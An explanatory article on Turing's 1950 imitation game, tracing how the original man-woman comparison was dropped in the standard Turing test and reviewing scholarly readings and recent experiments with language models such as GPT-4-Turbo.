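# The Turing test as a measure of machine intelligence, and what was lost from Turing's original imitation game

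## What Turing asked in 1950 and the game he described

The Turing test is a procedure for judging machine intelligence by conversation. In its familiar form, a person exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and then says which is which. The machine does well if people often take it for the human. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, wartime codebreaker and computer pioneer, published the idea in the philosophical journal *Mind* in October 1950. His paper begins with a game in which both hidden players are human. Turing then introduces the machine and asks for a comparison between the two sets of games, which most later versions of the test have dropped.

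### Why Turing changed the question

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but declines to define "machine" and "think". If the meaning of these words lies in how people commonly use them, he argues, then the question should be answered by an opinion survey such as a Gallup poll, which he considers absurd. He therefore replaces the question with another that is "closely related to it" and expressed in "relatively unambiguous words". Later in the paper, he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

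The common usage of "machine" would have settled the question of whether machines can think against Turing. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, quotes a dictionary definition of the time that contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". The same entry also applies the word to a person who acts from mere habit, "without intelligence". On that definition, a thinking machine is close to a contradiction in terms. Turing had taken part in two rounds of loose debate on mind and machine in the philosophy department at Manchester in October and December 1949, and one of the participants later quoted this entry against his proposal.

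Turing had already tried a game of this kind, with chess in place of conversation. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) discusses his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which describes the game. A rather poor chess player plays against an opponent in another room. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a chess program that a person works through by hand with pencil and paper. Turing remarked that the first player may find it hard to tell which he is playing, and said he had done a less tidy version of the experiment.

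### The man-woman game

The game Turing described in 1950, which he called the "imitation game", has three players. A is a man, B is a woman, and C, the interrogator, can be either. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is the man and which is the woman. At the end, C must say either that X is the man and Y is the woman, or the reverse.

C asks the players questions. In Turing's example, C asks X how long his or her hair is. If X is A, the man, he wants C to decide wrongly, so he might lie and reply, "My hair is shingled, and the longest strands are about nine inches long." (A shingle was a woman's haircut, short and tapered at the neck.) The lie is specific and fits the person he is pretending to be, and C cannot check it.

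B's goal is to help C. Turing thinks her best strategy "is probably to give truthful answers". She can say that she is the woman and tell C not to listen to the other player, but this doesn't help her, because A can type the same words.

The man-woman game has one deceiver and one honest witness. Popular accounts often overlook the witness. Popular Science's *Lie Like A Lady* quotes Karl MacDorman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, on a game in which "a man and a computer compete in pretending", and a reader could easily picture two impostors side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes both hidden players as wanting C to pick them as the woman, but only the man has to lie. B's honesty makes the game harder for A, because C can always compare A's invented answers with a real woman's.

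### The machine takes the man's part

Turing then asks how the game will turn out if a machine replaces the man as A. Specifically, he asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" with the machine as with the man. These two questions replace his original question of whether machines can think.

The replacement question concerns two error rates. Suppose that experimenters run a large number of man-woman games and record the share in which C decides wrongly; call it *e*(man). They then run a large number of games with a machine as A and record the same share, *e*(machine). The machine does well if

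*e*(machine) ≥ *e*(man).

Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* likewise says that the machine must fool the interrogator at least as often as the man does in the man-woman game. The man's rate is the baseline, and without it the machine's rate means very little. A machine that misleads the interrogator in 25 per cent of games falls short if men do so in 40 per cent, but succeeds if men do so in only 20 per cent.

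Turing's wording doesn't make clear whether the machine should pass for a woman or simply for a human being, and scholars have argued about this for decades. Either way, the test compares how often the interrogator guesses wrong when the machine plays with how often the interrogator guesses wrong when a man plays in its place.

### What the typed channel keeps out and the questions let in

C cannot see, touch or hear the other players. Turing wants the answers typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter, a device that types out in one room what someone keys in from another. When the players are a man and a woman, this prevents a voice from ending the game at once. When a machine plays, the more principled reason is that the arrangement draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Even if engineers could manufacture artificial skin, Turing sees little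 point in using it to make a thinking machine look more human. He does not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The players may brag as much as they like about their charms, strength or heroism, but C cannot demand a practical demonstration.

This too has a precedent in the 1948 report. Temtsin and Bartneck recount that Turing rejected building a complete artificial body as too slow and impractical, and proposed instead to investigate a "brain" with, at most, organs of sight, speech and hearing.

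The channel is narrow, but Turing says that question and answer can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample exchange covers three of them. Asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the hidden player declines, claiming never to have been able to write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, which is a hundred too low (elsewhere in the paper Turing expects a machine to make arithmetical mistakes on purpose). Given a chess endgame, the player finds the mating move after fifteen seconds.

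C chooses the topics and can ask follow-up questions, so a machine prepared for only one subject would soon struggle. Turing illustrates the value of follow-up questions with an oral examination on a sonnet, which he describes as the same game without player B. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the candidate replies that it would not scan. When the examiner points out that "a winter's day" would scan, the candidate agrees but says that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing says that examiners use such questioning to discover whether someone understands a thing or has merely "learnt it parrot fashion". Conversation cannot test everything, since C can ask about swimming but will never see anybody swim. Turing accepts this limit because he regards whatever conversation cannot test as irrelevant to thinking.

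### The criterion and the forecast

Turing calls the game "the proposed criterion" and, two pages later, "our criterion for 'thinking'". He restricts the machines to digital computers and asks "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", not how the computers of 1950 would perform. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that he set no duration for the game, did not say that it needed one, and did not specify how many games to play before judging the machine.

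Some pages later, before turning to objections, Turing predicts how well machines will play the game. He believes that in about fifty years programmers will be able to make computers with room for some 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) play very well. After questioning the players for five minutes, an average interrogator will have at most a 70 per cent chance of "making the right identification". He also predicts that by the end of the century one will be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

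Turing's forecast was a prediction of how far programmers would have got by about the year 2000, not a criterion for thinking. He nowhere says that a machine which misleads 30 per cent of interrogators for five minutes can therefore think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction. The percentage and the time limit are adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing fixed to make one prediction, and the test could be a good one even if that prediction was badly wrong. This reading fits a 1952 radio discussion in which, as Proudfoot reports, Turing said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass the unrestricted test. He may have grown more cautious in two years, but it seems more likely that he had a harder performance in mind than the one he had forecast for the end of the century.

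The two standards can differ widely in practice. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) ran 37 man-woman games with no time limit, and the interrogators decided wrongly in 21 of them (57 per cent). A machine that only just fulfilled the forecast would mislead people little more than half as often as those men did. The sample is small, and the true error rate could plausibly be as low as 41 per cent, but that is still well above the forecast's 30. In another 37 games, a computer program took the man's part and misled the interrogator once. Organisers of Turing test contests have nevertheless treated the forecast as a pass mark.

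The program in that experiment, GPT-4-Turbo, was a language model, which is a program trained on a very large collection of human writing to predict the next piece of text. It can write a whole reply by repeating such predictions. Developers usually train language models further to hold a conversation, and most recent trials of the test have used such models.

### One name, several tests

The phrase "Turing test" covers more than one procedure. In the *original test*, which Turing states first, the experimenter checks whether the interrogator errs as often when a machine replaces the man as in the man-woman game. In the *standard test*, which came later and is now usual, the interrogator faces a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, argued that the 1950 paper contains both tests and that Turing took them to be equivalent,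 but that they are not, since they can give different results. In the original test, the machine and the man play A in separate rounds, and the experimenter compares how often each succeeds, as Sterrett explains in *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*. The standard test sets the machine directly against a human who has nobody to impersonate. It also has no man-woman games to supply a baseline, so the experimenter must set the threshold for success some other way.

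The standard test has two versions. In the *three-player version*, the interrogator, who counts as a player, questions two hidden players side by side. In the *two-player version*, the interrogator questions one hidden player and must say whether it is a human or a machine. Turing described a form of the two-player version in the 1952 broadcast, with a jury in place of the single interrogator. Proudfoot notes that Turing saw a risk that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration".

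Experimenters have practical reasons to prefer two players. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used one interrogator and one witness talking for five minutes, because this is easier to run and the result does not depend on how humanlike a third player seems. But the interrogator no longer has an honest witness to compare with the machine, and has to judge it against a remembered idea of how people talk.

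### What a pass could show

Passing a test of this kind might be a *sufficient sign* of intelligence, meaning that anything that passes is intelligent. It might be a *necessary sign*, meaning that anything that fails is not intelligent. Or the test might be a *graded measure* that places machines on a scale of intelligence.

Turing treats success in the game as a sufficient sign of thinking, but expressly not a necessary one. He considers the objection that machines may do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing calls this objection "a very strong one", but replies that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can nevertheless be built to play the game satisfactorily. A machine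 that fails may therefore still think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, which the interrogator could expose by asking whether it was a machine. Since a thinking machine could fail, success in the game cannot be a definition of thinking, and Proudfoot records that Turing said in 1952 that he did not want to give one.

It is less clear how strongly a pass is meant to show intelligence. On a strict view, nothing could pass without intelligence, so a single conceivable exception refutes the test, even one that nobody could build. On a weaker view, a pass is good evidence that later evidence can overturn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a version of the weaker view, in which each level of success should raise one's confidence. The increase depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator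 and the human player are, and how many separate sessions the machine has passed, so one short game against inexpert opponents would be weak evidence.

Turing provides no scale for measuring how well a machine thinks. If one machine misleads 40 per cent of interrogators and another misleads 20 per cent, there may be a better case for saying that the first one thinks, but it does not follow that it thinks twice as well, or better at all. Proudfoot mentions that changing the age or linguistic ability of the human player would make the machine's task easier or harder and so provide a rough scale, but adds that nobody knows whether this would help researchers get from simple chatbots to human-level AI.

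## Disagreements about which game Turing meant

Turing states the rules of the imitation game once, at the start of his paper, and then keeps changing the players. Player A tries to mislead the interrogator, C, and player B tries to help C. Gonçalves counts four pairings of A and B.

| Page in *Mind* | Player A | Player B | Turing's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | man | woman | "a man (A), a woman (B), and an interrogator (C)" |
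| 434 | machine | woman (implied) | "a machine takes the part of A in this game" |
| 441 | digital computer | another machine | "the machine in question (as B) and the mimicking digital computer (as A)" |
| 442 | digital computer | man | "the part of B being taken by a man" |

The woman in the second row is an inference. Turing puts a machine in A's place and says nothing about B, so B is presumably still a woman. Eight pages later, Turing makes B a man without remarking on the change. The pairing of two machines comes from a passage on what computers can do in principle. Turing argues there that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can copy any machine that moves in jumps from one definite state to another, so an interrogator who questioned both could not tell them apart.

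Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who thought it "a pity" that Turing "was not clearer about what the game was exactly". Others have found Turing clear enough but disagree about what he meant.

### The literal reading

Some readers interpret page 434 literally. When Turing puts a machine in A's place "in this game", he does not change B, C's task, or the form of C's verdict, so it seems the machine must do what the man did. Turing says more plainly here than anywhere else in the paper that he is replacing his original question.

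Readers who start from this passage still arrive at different tests. Genova (1994) and Hayes and Ford (1995) read it as a gender test, in which the machine has to pass as a woman. Piccinini (2000), in *Turing's Rules for the Imitation Game*, describes a version in which the machine simulates a man who is imitating a woman, while C, who does not know the real purpose of the test, tries to tell the woman from the man. Sterrett emphasizes comparing the success rates of a man and a machine that attempt the same impersonation in separate rounds. Traiger (2000) also distinguishes this game from a contest between a human and a machine. *Imitating Gender as a Measure for Artificial Intelligence* reports another interpretation, by Lassègue (1996), in which the man imitates both the woman and the machine. This is hard to reconcile with Turing's first description of the game, which includes no machine.

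The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the next page, where Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give answers "that would naturally be given by a man". A defender can reply that this man is player A, who is impersonating a woman, and that the machine imitates him doing so. That reply does not explain page 448, where Turing discusses the claim that C could "distinguish the machine from the man" by setting problems in arithmetic. Someone trying to tell a man from a woman would have little reason to set sums, and someone who did not know that a machine was playing would not try to detect one. On page 453 the two players are a man with telepathic powers and a digital computer, and no woman plays the game anywhere after page 434.

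Sterrett can accept all these passages, because on her account the paper contains two tests that Turing took to be equivalent. The drawback of her account is that Turing must have switched from one test to the other either without noticing or without caring.

The wording on page 442 suggests that he did just that. Turing has been asking whether any imaginable digital computer would do well in the imitation game. He now says that this is "equivalent" to asking whether one particular computer, with more storage, more speed and a suitable program, could play A satisfactorily against a man. His reason is that digital computers are universal, meaning that any one of them can be programmed to do the work of any other. This is a good reason for discussing one computer instead of all of them, but it has no bearing on whether B is a woman or a man. If Turing had thought that B's sex mattered, he would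 have needed a second reason, and he gives none. (He also calls the computer C in this passage, having already given that letter to the interrogator.)

### The standard reading

The other main camp holds that Turing always meant a contest between a machine and a human, and that the game with a man and a woman only introduces it. Moor, Piccinini and Jack Copeland, a philosopher who has edited Turing's papers, all read him this way. In his introduction to the 1950 paper in *The Essential Turing*, Copeland (2004) relies on page 442 and on two later radio talks. In 1951 Turing asked whether a computer could "imitate a brain", with no mention of sex, and in 1952 he said that the machine must "pretend to be a man". Copeland concludes that Turing probably did not want the computer to impersonate a woman. Piccinini goes further, arguing that several independent lines of evidence support the same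 conclusion and that scholars should treat the matter as settled.

"A man" on page 442 probably means a human being, even though Turing distinguished carefully between a man and a woman at the start. He often uses the word this way. When he specifies what may count as a machine, he says he wishes to exclude "men born in the usual manner", and he can hardly have wanted to leave women eligible. His sample questions also fit a contest between human and machine. C asks about hair in the man-woman game, but once the machine joins, the questions are about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position, which would be little use for telling a man from a woman.

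If Turing wanted a machine to pass for a human being, the man-woman game on page 434 is harder to explain, because he could have described that test in a sentence without it. His biographer, Andrew Hodges, calls the game a "red herring" and the passage one of the few that Turing did not write "with perfect lucidity". Some of the later text supports Hodges's reading. When Turing imagines people running the game, on page 436, he has them collect statistics on how often the interrogator is right, but does not mention collecting the same statistics for a man and a woman. His forecast for the end of the century is also a percentage with no such comparison.

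Copeland rejects the view that the man-woman game is a red herring and treats it as "part of the protocol for scoring the test". The men's results would be the baseline for a computer that imitates a human being. This reading makes sense of Turing's question whether C will "decide wrongly as often", which Hodges has to treat as a slip. But the two error rates then come from different tasks, since C is looking for a man in one set of games and a machine in the other. Turing does not explain why, if C mistakes the man for the woman in 40 per cent of games, 40 per cent should also be the right figure for a machine passing itself off as human. The literal reading avoids this problem because C has the same task in both sets of games.

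### A thought experiment and its critics

Both camps assume that Turing had one definite test in mind. Gonçalves thinks this assumption is the mistake, and that Turing changed the players deliberately. He compares the changes to what the physicist Ernst Mach called the basic method of thought experiments, which is to vary the conditions, continuously if possible, and see whether our expectations still hold. In Mach's example, a stone falls to the ground. If we imagine it higher and higher up, there is no height, even the distance of the moon, at which we would expect it to stop falling, so we come to think of the moon itself as falling.

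In Gonçalves's view, Turing varies the players of the imitation game in the same way. The general question is whether A can imitate the stereotypes that people associate with B well enough to deceive C, despite the physical differences between A and B. Two of the pairings work as controls because the answer is known. A man can pass for a woman on paper, as people knew from parlour games, and a digital computer can pass for another machine. Turing extends the second case to a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities rather than separate digits. The analyser would give a slightly inaccurate value for π, so the computer can imitate it by choosing at random among five values between 3.12 and 3.16, mostly 3.14. The other two pairings, machine with woman and machine with man, are the open cases. Because imitation succeeds in the controls, the reader should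 find it harder to say why it must fail in these. If Gonçalves is right, readers don't need to choose between the version of the game on page 434 and the one on page 442.

Gonçalves supports this with a history of the quarrels that led to the paper. From 1946 the physicist Douglas Hartree objected publicly to the phrase "electronic brain", arguing that the machines could do only what their operators instructed them to do. Two of Turing's colleagues at Manchester, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, joined the dispute in 1949. Jefferson held that a machine without feelings could not equal a brain. In Gonçalves's reconstruction, Polanyi led Turing away from chess, his favourite example for years, by arguing that a machine can play it automatically because its rules can be specified. Turing had written in 1948 that learning languages would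 be the "most impressive" field for a machine, "since it is the most human of these activities", but he had put it aside because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. Jefferson's lecture of June 1949, which treated speech as what distinguishes humans from other animals, gave Turing a reason to return to language.

Jefferson's lecture may also explain why Turing's game includes a man and a woman. Jefferson argued that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that no automaton could show. His example was the electric tortoises built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. A person might mistake one for a real tortoise, he said, but another tortoise would soon find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Gonçalves sees this as the origin of player B, the woman, who is the real thing placed beside the imitation to expose it. In this reading, making the players'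 sex the thing to be imitated let Turing answer Jefferson's argument on its own terms.

The evidence for the move from chess to conversation is fairly good, although part of it is Polanyi's own account in a 1958 book. The evidence on gender is weaker. Turing's copy of Jefferson's lecture survives, with heavy pencil marks beside two passages. In one, Jefferson lists what a machine would have to feel before he would call it the equal of a brain, including being "charmed by sex". In the other, he describes Descartes' views on speech. Neither marked passage is the one about tortoises, and the 1950 paper does not mention tortoises or hormones. Gonçalves acknowledges that Turing did not answer that challenge directly.

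It is also unclear how seriously Turing meant the game to be carried out. His friend and student Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle", and said that he intended it less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" for the view that computers could behave intelligently. Gonçalves emphasizes this, along with Turing's description of what he has just written as "recitations tending to produce belief". But Turing applies that phrase only to the two preceding paragraphs, which compare the mind to an atomic pile and to an onion. In the next paragraph he writes that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast will come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". He also says that if telepathy exists, the players will have to sit in a "telepathy-proof room". He may have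 been joking, but he was still describing a test that somebody would run. Turing may well have intended the game both as a thought experiment for readers in 1950 and as a real experiment with interrogators in 2000. A real experiment needs a definite B, so Gonçalves still faces the choice he hoped to avoid.

### Did Turing offer a definition?

Many commentators have taken the game as an operational definition, which gives the meaning of a word by describing a procedure for checking whether it applies. Copeland quotes Hodges, the philosopher Ned Block and the psychologist Robert French as holding this view, and the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking" as early as 1956. Proudfoot reports that French summed up the idea as "what acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent". Turing's own word was "criterion", and he admitted that a thinking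 machine might fail the game, so the game cannot be a definition of this kind. Copeland compares success in the game to breathing spontaneously, which shows that somebody is alive but does not define life.

Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, argues that Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" to revise the concept of thinking. He reads Turing's remark about the Gallup poll as a rejection of any definition that follows ordinary usage. On this reading, the game is an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a story built to draw out a particular judgement. Turing hides the machine, lets C ask about anything, and keeps C's attention on the conversation alone. A reader who can picture a machine doing well under these conditions has already admitted, without anyone having to build one, that a thinking machine is conceivable.

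Miłkowski concedes that this comes close to a modest kind of definition, one that makes a vague word more precise. He also says that Turing replaces the notion of thinking with a sharper notion of intelligence. The text supports this second claim less well, because Turing hardly uses the word "intelligence" outside his title and nearly always writes about thinking, sometimes in inverted commas.

### Intelligence and the observer

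None of this explains why Turing chose to measure a machine by its questioner's mistakes rather than by marking its answers to a set of problems. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, finds his reason in the last section of the 1948 report that describes the chess game, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing writes there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". The same object may therefore seem intelligent to one person but not to another who has found out the rules it follows.

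Turing then proposes the chess game as "a little experiment on these lines". *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) regards it as the prototype of the 1950 game. Turing already calls the three men A, B and C. C has to tell whether he is playing A or the paper machine, which B works by hand. B should be both a mathematician and a chess player so that he can work it fairly fast. Choosing a poor player for C fits the remark about rules, since an expert might see how the machine picks its moves and no longer be tempted to imagine intelligence behind them.

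Turing's chess game has no woman in it and nobody pretends to be one, so it gives the standard reading a precedent from two years before the 1950 paper. It also has no baseline. Łupkowski also points out that C faces a single opponent, and he reconstructs the later test as having two parties, an interrogator and the machine. This seems wrong for the 1950 paper, where Turing compares the game to an oral examination and describes the examination as the game "with the player B omitted". He would not have needed to say this if B were not normally present.

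Proudfoot proposes that Turing regarded intelligence as what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. Colour is the usual example, and beauty and moral goodness may be others. On one view, an object is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and light waves alone cannot explain what redness is. For a computer, the normal observer would be Turing's average interrogator, and the normal conditions would be a game with no limit on the questions. A computer that appears intelligent to that interrogator in that game is intelligent, although one that does not may be intelligent too. On this interpretation, "emotional" does not mean irrational. Proudfoot also denies that intelligence is simply a matter of each observer's opinion, because Turing held that it depends partly on the object's properties and because not every observer is qualified to judge.

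This account fits the odd form of the question on page 434 better than any other, since Turing asks there whether the interrogator will decide wrongly, not what the machine can do. But the phrase "emotional concept" does not occur in the 1950 paper, and Peter Millican reads the 1948 passage as a warning about prejudice. On his reading, people's judgements of intelligence do depend on their assumptions, and they should be on their guard. Words like "temptation" and "imagine" suit that interpretation at least as well. In 1950 Turing also says that examiners use question and answer to discover whether someone "really understands something", which suggests that the understanding is present or absent before the examiner asks anything. The argument also has a gap, because an interrogator who takes the man for the woman has made a mistake about sex and need not have been impressed by his mind. C's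 wrong decision implies that the machine appears intelligent only if we add that C takes human beings to be intelligent and the machine to be one of them.

Shlomo Danziger argues that what counted for Turing was whether society, rather than a single interrogator, would come to see machines as intelligent. On his reading, machines that did well in the game would change people's attitudes, and that change, rather than success in the game itself, would make it right to call them intelligent. The best support for this reading is Turing's prediction that educated people would accept the idea of thinking machines by about 2000. Gonçalves also connects that prediction closely with Turing's forecast about the game, treating the prediction as a plainer statement of the same belief.

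Turing seems to have kept his prediction about the game separate from his prediction about how people will talk. He makes the first in answer to "the more accurate form of the question". He then calls the original question too meaningless to discuss, and only after that, with a "Nevertheless", does he make the second. The phrase "our criterion for 'thinking'" also counts against Danziger, since Turing applies it to the game and not to public opinion. Turing's rejection of a Gallup poll is weaker evidence against Danziger than it looks, because Turing could refuse to settle the question by the usage of 1950 and still expect usage to improve. But he never makes that improvement a condition for a machine to think.

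### What Turing meant and which test is better

Copeland's version is probably the closest to what Turing meant. From page 435 onwards, Turing writes about a machine and a human being whose sex does not matter, and he never withdraws the comparison with the man-woman game that he makes on page 434. Copeland still has to substitute a human being of either sex in a sentence where Turing left a woman, but every reading requires at least one change of this kind.

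Knowing which test Turing meant does not settle which test people should use. Sterrett thinks he believed the two were equivalent. If so, he had no preference between them, and if they can give different results, he was wrong to think them equivalent. She argues that the original test is better because of what each test demands of its players. A researcher could fully accept Piccinini's reading of the text and still have good reasons to use the original test, in which men pretend to be women.

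## What a contest of deception about identity tests

Sterrett bases her case for the original test on how the game works, so it doesn't depend on whether Turing noticed that he had described two tests. She mainly argues that pretending to be someone else takes thought, whereas people can get through much of ordinary conversation with little thought. If she is right, a machine that pretends as successfully as people do has shown some intelligence, even if it is unlike a person in other ways.

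### Why pretending should take thought

Her argument has four premises:

1. In the original test, the man and the machine have the same task. Each tries to pass as a woman, and neither is one.
2. To do this well, a player must notice when the answer that comes naturally would give the game away, hold it back, and make up one that the interrogator will believe.
3. Being resourceful in this way, and critical of one's own habits, is a mark of intelligence.
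4. The experimenter compares how often the man and the machine succeed. Nobody compares what they say.

A machine that succeeds as often as men do has therefore given evidence of intelligence, and it did not succeed simply by resembling a man. A machine that answered every question the way a man naturally does would probably lose, because the interrogator would recognise the answers as a man's.

To show what a pretender has to do, Sterrett describes a 1964 episode of *To Tell the Truth*, a television game where three contestants all claim to be the same person and a panel questions them to find the real one. The real one in this episode was Don Hutchison, a professional sponge diver based in Florida. A panellist asked one of the impostors to name the most dangerous enemy a diver faces, and he replied that it was "our carelessness". When the panellist pressed him for a living creature, he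 named sharks and barracuda but added that nothing was really dangerous. Three of the four panellists voted for him. Although he did not know what a diver would have said, he had a fair idea of what people who had never dived would accept.

Sterrett thinks this kind of invention shows intelligence because so much everyday talk is habit. People greet each other, sympathise and make small talk in phrases they have used hundreds of times. She compares this with a mechanical skill such as tying knots. A knot-tying test still works if the candidate knows the knots beforehand and has practised them until he no longer has to think, but an intelligence test doesn't work if he has practised the answers. A man's habits of speech are like the practised knots, and in the man-woman game they work against him. Gender suits the purpose because people start drawing gendered responses from children before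 the children know their own names, but Sterrett would accept any other part of human life that forced players to examine their ingrained responses.

Because the man and the machine play in separate rounds, the machine can also outperform the man. Sterrett imagines a man who succeeds in 1 per cent of his games and a computer that succeeds in 3 per cent. She holds that the standard test does not allow for such a result. Her claim seems too strong, since interrogators can judge the machine to be the human in more than half of the games, as happened with the language model GPT-4.5 in a recent trial. But the human in that trial was not pretending to be anything, so the machine did not outperform the human at the same task.

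### How the same machine can pass or fail

Suppose a machine plays 100 games as A and passes as the woman in 30 of them. It has done better than men if they fool the same interrogators in 20 games out of 100, but much worse if they fool them in 45. The machine gives the same answers in both cases, and the only difference is how hard people find the task. If an experimenter skipped the men's games and used a fixed pass mark, the machine would pass at 30 per cent and fail at 50 per cent, however well men could do.

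The comparison also reduces the effect of unusually good or bad interrogators. Suppose men fool the interrogators in 20 per cent of games and the machine does so in 30 per cent. With sharper interrogators, the men's rate might drop to 10 per cent and the machine's to 15. The machine would still be ahead, although it would now miss a 30 per cent pass mark. Sterrett says that the original test tends to "screen off" the interrogator's skill. This works only if interrogators who are better at catching men are also better at catching machines. An interrogator who knows the mistakes language models usually make, but has no special skill at telling men from women, would lower the machine's rate without changing the men's.

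Detecting a small difference between the men's success rate and the machine's would take many games. If men succeed in 40 games out of 100 and the machine in 30 out of 100, the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size, an experimenter would need about 350 games with men and another 350 with the machine.

### What the standard test drops

The first thing lost is the human baseline. Any fixed pass mark that replaces it will be too easy to reach with gullible interrogators and too hard with shrewd ones.

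In the standard test, the man and the machine also no longer have the same task, since only the machine has to impersonate anyone. Sterrett says that this gives the human an advantage. She also thinks it makes the interrogator's skill decisive. The experimenter wants a way to tell thinking machines from unthinking ones, but the test relies on the interrogator to tell a machine from a human being unaided. A machine may succeed because it is good or because the interrogator asked poor questions.

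In the original test, the interrogator may not know that a machine is playing, since Turing does not say whether he is told. Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, point out that an interrogator trying to tell a man from a woman has no reason to think of machines. He brings the same attitudes and skills to the machine's games as to the men's, which makes the two error rates comparable. In the standard test he knows that one player is a machine, so he can look for signs of one. Hayes and Ford expect interrogators to get better at this as they become familiar with machines, which would make the test harder from year to year even under the same rules.

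In the two-player version, there is a danger that an unsuspecting interrogator might pass a bad machine by putting its odd replies down to human eccentricity. The danger is smaller in the man-woman game, because the interrogator has to choose between the machine and a real woman, and strange answers would make the interrogator choose the woman.

The last thing lost is a specific subject for the questions. In the man-woman game, C can ask about anything that women and men tend to experience or describe differently. Hayes and Ford mention the linguist Robin Lakoff's finding that American women used a wider range of colour words than men, and would distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would say "red". A man who knows this can use such words himself, but the woman may notice and challenge him to discuss colours, and he would have to keep up. He needs to know how the members of a particular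 group speak, what other people believe about them, and when a detail would look forced. Being human is a much vaguer identity to test. An interrogator in the standard test can still ask searching questions, but a machine can invent whatever sort of person is easiest to play.

### An experiment with men and a language model

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) describe the GPT-4-Turbo experiment mentioned earlier, which restored the baseline, in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They ran 84 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and discarded ten, two because OpenAI's servers failed and eight because someone had misunderstood their role. This left 185 participants in 37 games of each kind. The interrogator sat in one room with two laptops, one for each hidden player, and had to wait for a player's reply before sending that player another message. The games had no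 time limit, and the interrogator ended each one by sticking a labelled note on each laptop and leaving the room.

| | Man-woman games | Computer games |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | a man pretending to be a woman | GPT-4-Turbo pretending to be a human |
| Player B | a woman | a man, a woman or a non-binary person |
| Labels on the notes | "Man" and "Woman" | "Computer" and "Human" |
| Correct identifications | 16 of 37 (43 per cent) | 36 of 37 (97 per cent) |
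| Average length | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |

The gap is far too wide to be luck, even in a sample this small. The machine's true success rate is very unlikely to exceed 14 per cent, well below the lowest plausible rate for the men. The interrogators also decided about the machine ten minutes sooner on average, which suggests they found it easier to identify.

Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues argue that the five-minute limit in many other trials discourages interrogators from probing further. They also found that a game's length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, but this does not show that a time limit would be harmless. The interrogators chose when to stop, and presumably most stopped when they felt sure, so we can learn little from the short games about interrogators who run out of time while undecided.

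The result is weaker evidence about language models in general. GPT-4-Turbo was already an old model by late 2026, and its instructions probably made it easier to catch. Temtsin and colleagues told it to play a student at the university, but also to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences", to answer questions strictly, and seldom to ask one back. It was also told to make frequent grammatical mistakes and leave out punctuation, a combination few students would use in a chat. Models of the same family have done much better in other experiments when prompted to play a casual, slangy young person, although those experiments used the two-player version and a time limit.

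This test also differs somewhat from the one Sterrett recommends. Temtsin and colleagues follow Copeland's reading of Turing, in which the machine imitates a human being and the man-woman games serve only for scoring. They told the model to choose a unisex name so that it would come across as a generic human for as long as possible. The interrogators knew that one player was a computer, and the human player did not have to pretend. The man and the machine therefore had different tasks, and the two groups of interrogators were looking for different things. The groups also differed in background, since computer scientists could not take part in the computer games, while students of computing and data science made up more than half of the participants in the man-woman games.

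The experiment shows that GPT-4-Turbo, with this prompt, was much worse at passing for human than men were at passing for women. It doesn't show whether the model could have passed for a woman as often as the men did. To test that, the experimenters would have had to run another set of games with the "Man" and "Woman" labels and the model in the man's place.

### Would 50 per cent do as well?

The men in New Zealand fooled the interrogators in 57 per cent of games, which is not reliably different from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Temtsin and colleagues therefore suggest that experimenters working under similar conditions could use 50 per cent as the baseline instead of running man-woman games.

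An earlier experiment, reported in *Testing the Turing Test* (Adam, Hershberg and colleagues, 2004), gave a somewhat different result. Fourteen men and fourteen women answered the same 15 written questions, the women truthfully and the men trying to pass as women. An assistant paired the answers, and ten female interrogators judged which of each pair came from the man. The men fooled them in 42 per cent of cases. One man fooled every interrogator who judged him, and another fooled none.

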